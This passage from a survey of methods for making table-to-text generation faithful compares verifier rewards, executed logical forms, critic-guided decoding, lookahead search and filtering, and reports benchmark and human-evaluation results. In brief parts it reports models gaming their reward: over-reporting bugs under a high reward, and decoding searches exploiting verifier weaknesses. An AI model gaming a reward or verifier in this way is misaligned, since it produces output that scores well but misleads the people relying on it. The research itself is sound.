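Setting the reward far above the threshold causes a different problem. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained two models to find bugs in programs, with a reward for each bug that a test confirmed. At twice the threshold, the models recognized correct programs about as well as before. At three times the threshold, they labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%, because the high reward had trained them to report bugs everywhere. Starting with a high reward and lowering it once the model had improved worked better. On the harder version of the facts-and-rules task, a model trained this way gave at least 67%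 honest answers throughout the second phase, while models that started with the lower reward fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

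## Is it better to compute or check the facts while the text is being written?

Training with a verifier reward makes false sentences less likely, but the trained model then writes without the verifier, so nothing catches the false sentences it still produces. A system can instead use a program or a verifier every time it writes, either to compute a fact before putting it into words or to check the words and discard any that the table does not support.

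### From a logical form to a sentence

Suppose a system is to say something about silver medals in the medal table:

1. It chooses an operation and writes it as a logical form, `avg(filter_greater(all_rows, gold, 1), silver)`.
2. A program runs the form. The filter keeps Canada and Mexico, the nations with more than one gold. They have 1 and 3 silvers, so the average is 2.
3. A language model puts the form and its result into words: "The nations with more than one gold medal won 2 silver medals on average."

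The arithmetic is exact, but the model can still describe the result incorrectly. If it leaves out the filter and writes "The nations won 2 silver medals on average", the sentence is false, because the average for all three nations is 2.33.

Alonso and Agirre (2023), in *Automatic Logical Forms Improve Fidelity in Table-to-Text Generation*, built a system of this kind called TlT. One network proposes several logical forms, following a grammar that allows only well-formed programs. The system runs each form on the table and rejects those that return false. A fine-tuned GPT-2 then turns the most probable remaining form into a sentence. Volunteers judged sentences about 90 tables:

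| What the sentence writer received | Faithful |
|---|---|
| Table only (figure from an earlier study) | 20.2% |
| Table and selected values | 44.9% |
| Table, selected values and automatic logical form | 75.0% |
| Table and human-written logical form | 82.4% |

The rise from 44.9% to 75.0% is a relative gain of 67%. The comparison is fair because both systems received the same values, but those values came from the human-written logical form behind each reference sentence. About a fifth of the values were results of calculations, like the 2 in the silver-medal sentence, so TlT often started with the answer and only had to find a program that produced it.

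Nobody supplies such values for a new table. Without them, only 4.9% of TlT's logical forms matched the human-written ones, and its BLEU score was slightly below that of a model that wrote directly from the table. But a true sentence about a different fact also lowers both scores, and Alonso and Agirre did not have people judge this version, so its faithfulness is unknown.

They also examined a sample of the false sentences that GPT-2 wrote from human-written forms. In 40%, it garbled a comparison, for example by writing "smaller" for "larger" or leaving out "most". In 33%, it omitted part of the form, often a whole filter. The rest contained other errors, such as "foulisco" for "francisco".

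### Starting from facts that are already true

Zhao and colleagues' LoFT does not need a person to supply values, though it still starts from a selection of the table's columns. A script fills in program templates until it has 20 logical forms that return true. BART writes a sentence from each one, an entailment model removes the sentences it classifies as unsupported, and the system picks five of the rest at random. For the golfers' table, one of the five sentences correctly gives the average earnings of Hale Irwin and Dana Quigley as 19,663,467.

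LoFT scored 57.7 on SP-Acc, compared with 50.8 for R2D2, which was trained using deliberately false sentences. Human judges found 75.0% of LoFT's statements faithful and 71.5% of R2D2's, a gap that could be due to chance with 250 statements per system. The improvement in variety was much clearer, with judges choosing LoFT's statements as the best at covering different parts of the table for 29 of 50 tables and R2D2's for 5.

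Every logical form was true, so the errors in the unfaithful quarter of LoFT's statements must have arisen when BART turned the forms into sentences, and the filter then missed them. BART had trained on LogicNLG sentences paired with logical forms from a semantic parser, and some of the forms did not match their sentences, which is one likely cause of the errors.

### Filling the blanks in the right order

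Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SORTIE*, start from a template with blanks, as in coarse-to-fine generation, but fill each blank by running a small program. For the medal table, a template might be "___ nations won ___ silver medals, the most of any." The number of nations depends on the number of medals, so the system fills the second blank first:

1. `MAX(silver)` returns 3.
2. `COUNT(FILTER(silver, EQ(3)))` returns 2, for Mexico and Colombia.

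The sentence becomes "2 nations won 3 silver medals, the most of any."

The training sentences came without programs, so a script searched for common programs that return the right value. Many of these return it only by coincidence, and the parser behind SP-Acc has the same problem. SORTIE gradually gives more weight to the programs its network rates most plausible. Without this step, SP-Acc on LogicNLG fell from 49.3 to 42.3, about the same as GPT-2 alone.

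These results allow a rough comparison with a verifier reward, because Chen and colleagues had used the same small GPT-2 and the same dataset:

| Method | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc |
|---|---|---|
| Parser reward | 42.1 → 43.1 | 68.7 → 67.7 |
| SORTIE | 42.2 → 49.3 | 73.0 → 79.9 |

SORTIE raised SP-Acc seven times as much as the reward did, even though the reward came from the parser that computes SP-Acc. Its gains ranged from 5.7 to 11.5 points when larger models and two other datasets are included. Human raters also gave it the highest score for factual correctness on LogicNLG, 1.73 out of 2, compared with 1.63 for the next best system.

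The programs accounted for only part of the gain. SP-Acc fell to 46.8 when a network chose the entries for the blanks instead, and to 45.2 when the programs filled all the blanks at once. Filling the blanks in order evidently mattered at least as much as exact calculation.

SORTIE computes only the values that fill a template's blanks. If the template reads "Colombia won ___ more gold medals than Canada", no positive number can make it true, because Colombia won fewer. Its operators also handle only tables without nested headers.

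Some systems compute less while the text is being written. Trigg and Hougen describe methods that add sums, averages or ranks to the table beforehand, so that the model can copy them. This is simple and fast, but the designer has to anticipate which calculations a sentence might need. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), a language model writes references to fields in the data, and the system replaces them with the values. This prevents copying errors, although the model can still refer to the wrong field. On RotoWire, the text was generally worse than with ordinary generation, perhaps because sports prose is hard to write with such references.

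### Writing a program without running it

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LogToP*, have a large language model write a logic tree, a nested program like a logical form, before it writes the sentence. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 74,000 examples of table tasks, half of them logical descriptions. The prompt gives the type of inference, the relevant cells and five worked examples. The method never runs the tree on the table, so the model still does any calculation itself.

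| Model and dataset | SP-Acc without → with tree | NLI-Acc without → with tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, LogicNLG | 38.2 → 53.7 | 70.9 → 76.7 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B, LogicNLG | 46.2 → 51.0 | 55.5 → 68.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B, Logic2Text | 47.1 → 51.8 | 84.1 → 87.1 |
| Ordinary Llama 8B, Logic2Text | 48.6 → 44.5 | 80.7 → 79.4 |

Most models improved, but the ordinary Llama got worse because it often wrote faulty trees. The fine-tuned Llama scored 51.0 on LogicNLG, below LoFT (57.7) and SORTIE (57.8), although both use BART, an older and smaller model. In a check of 50 examples from each dataset, the fine-tuned model's sentence meant the same as the reference 42% of the time on Logic2Text and 20% on LogicNLG. These figures are a poor measure of faithfulness, because the check counted a true sentence about something else as wrong.

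Letting the model execute a logical form itself is an avoidable risk. In Trigg's test, GPT-5.1 followed all the steps correctly 80.7% of the time, and 71% of the time for sums and averages. Some of these failures were differences in format or text matching rather than wrong arithmetic.

*MURMUR* (2022) uses Python functions for the logical operations and a language model for the wording, and searches over different sequences of these steps. In a human evaluation on LogicNLG, it produced 26% more logically consistent summaries than prompting a model directly.

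### Checking each word

A verifier can also intervene before the sentence is complete. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, trained a classifier, the critic, to estimate whether the text so far matches the data. For each of the five most probable next tokens, the system calculates

score = log p(token) + λ × log p(match)

and writes the token with the highest score. Like confident decoding, this changes the choice of words without retraining the generator.

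Suppose the model has written "Canada won" and gives "2" a probability of 0.5 and "3" a probability of 0.3. The critic estimates the chance of matching the table as 0.1 for "2" and 0.9 for "3". With λ at 0.25, the value used for WebNLG, the weighted probabilities are 0.5 × 0.1^0.25 = 0.28 and 0.3 × 0.9^0.25 = 0.29, so "3" scores slightly higher. However, the critic is unreliable when the text is only a few words long, so Lango and Dušek raise λ gradually over the first five tokens. If the number is the third token, λ is only 0.15, and the incorrect "2" scores higher.

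On 100 WebNLG inputs, expert annotators found a major unsupported claim in 40% of the ordinary model's texts and 30% of those written with the basic critic. Omissions fell from 25% to 20%, so the gain in accuracy did not come from leaving facts out. For inputs with at least five triples, the share of texts with major unsupported claims fell by 20 percentage points.

The critic's training examples made a large difference. Training it to reject random wrong words worked well, but training it to reject words suggested by the fine-tuned generator reduced major unsupported claims only to 37%. The generator's suggestions are often correct alternatives to the word in the reference, so the critic probably learned to reject some good words.

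### Looking ahead

A partial sentence can seem acceptable even when no truthful ending exists, as with "Colombia has 5". TWEAK, from Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023), in *Think While You Write*, therefore has the generator complete the sentence for each candidate word and checks the continuation as well:

score = log p(text so far) + α × [w × support for text so far + (1 − w) × support for continuation]

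The weight w grows as the text gets longer, so the continuation counts most at the beginning. If the generator would continue "Colombia has 5" with "more silver medals than Canada", a good verifier can reject the 5 before the generator adds it to the sentence.

Qiu and colleagues tried an existing entailment model and a verifier that they trained to compare the text with each triple separately. These are T5's results on FactKB, a learned factuality score, and on BLEU:

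| Verifier | WebNLG, FactKB | WebNLG, BLEU | GenWiki, FactKB | GenWiki, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 58.9 | 14.7 | 37.3 |
| Entailment model | 32.7 | 51.7 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| Trained on triples | 33.3 | 57.3 | 17.5 | 30.6 |

The specially trained verifier worked better on WebNLG, the source of its training data. On GenWiki, which was not part of that data, the entailment model doubled the FactKB score while BLEU fell by more than two thirds. More faithful texts can differ from their references, but such a large drop suggests that the search also found poor text that the verifier scored highly. Like reward training, a search for high verifier scores can exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

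People compared the texts only on WebNLG, using 127 inputs. When they judged two texts different, they preferred the one generated with the specially trained verifier 59% of the time for faithfulness, which could be chance, and 46% of the time for readability. With the entailment model, the figures were 56% and 36%.

### Checking finished texts

It is simpler to let the model write several complete texts and have a verifier rank them or reject the bad ones. LoFT's entailment filter and DCVED's selector both work this way. This requires no changes to the generator and no access to its token probabilities, so it also works with models available only through an API.

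The costs differ greatly. For a 30-token sentence, with five candidate words per step for the critic and four candidates for the other methods, the work is roughly:

| Method | Tokens generated | Verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 30 | 0 |
| Ranking four finished texts | 120 | 4 |
| Critic at each word | 30 | 150 |
| Looking ahead at each word | 1,860 | 120 |

Looking ahead takes a lot of compute because the generator completes the sentence four times at every step. But it can still produce a usable sentence after one bad word, while a filter can only discard the sentence. If the generator assigns high probability to a misreading of a table cell, all four completions may contain the same error.

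A filter discards less text when the generator is more accurate. If 90% of the generator's sentences are true and the verifier is 95% accurate, the filter discards 14% of the sentences, and 99.4% of those it accepts are true. If only 20% are true, the same verifier accepts 23% of the sentences, and 83% of those are true. It would reject all four candidates about 35% of the time if their errors were independent, and the system would then have to generate more candidates or write nothing.

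### One verifier, two uses

A verifier with 60% accuracy would raise the share of true sentences from 20% to 27%, whether used as a filter or as the reward in one ideal round of training. Training can repeat this step on the model's new sentences, but running the same verifier twice on one sentence adds nothing. A weak verifier that errs at random can therefore improve the text more as a reward than as a filter. If it always makes the same mistake, training is riskier than filtering, because each round makes the errors the verifier accepts more common. A filter lets those errors through but does not make the generator produce more of them.

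Computing facts with a program avoids much of the dependence on a verifier's judgment. This is useful for counts, sums and comparisons, where learned verifiers are weakest. However, the system must choose and run a program for each claim, while a model trained with a verifier reward needs no more computation to use than before.

However, a program cannot determine whether a fact is worth reporting. "Canada's gold and bronze medals add up to 5" is true and easy to compute, but few readers would want it in a tournament report. TlT relied on human-written forms to select content, and LoFT chose among true statements at random. LoFT also produces single sentences, so a full report would need another component to select and arrange them. Training can help, for example with a content reward that makes a model more likely to include the facts that sports reporters mention, though such a reward has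 its own biases.

Some claims cannot be expressed as programs, including vague ones such as "Canada dominated the tournament" and most causal explanations. A system that writes only from logical forms leaves such claims out, which improves faithfulness but limits what it can say. Current systems also leave out some claims that a program could test. Trigg and Hougen note that most systems support only a few operations, such as sums and maximums, and handle trends poorly. A learned verifier can judge a wider range of sentences, including those that code verifiers cannot check, but less reliably.

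The evidence does not show that running programs is always the best way to write logical sentences. In Trigg and Hougen's comparison of eleven systems on LogicNLG, a model that learned to write its reasoning as rules in ordinary language had the highest SP-Acc, 61.0, slightly ahead of SORTIE and LoFT. None of the eleven used a verifier reward, and the evaluations of TlT, LoFT, SORTIE, LogToP, the critic and TWEAK don't include a model trained with one. A proper comparison with verifier rewards would use the same generator and verifier for both methods, then have people judge the texts.

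The same test could include a system that combines a reward during training with a check during writing. The two steps should use different verifiers. Errors that the training verifier accepts remain after training, so a filter based on the same verifier would miss many of them. A program that recalculates the numbers could catch some of the errors that an entailment model had rewarded.
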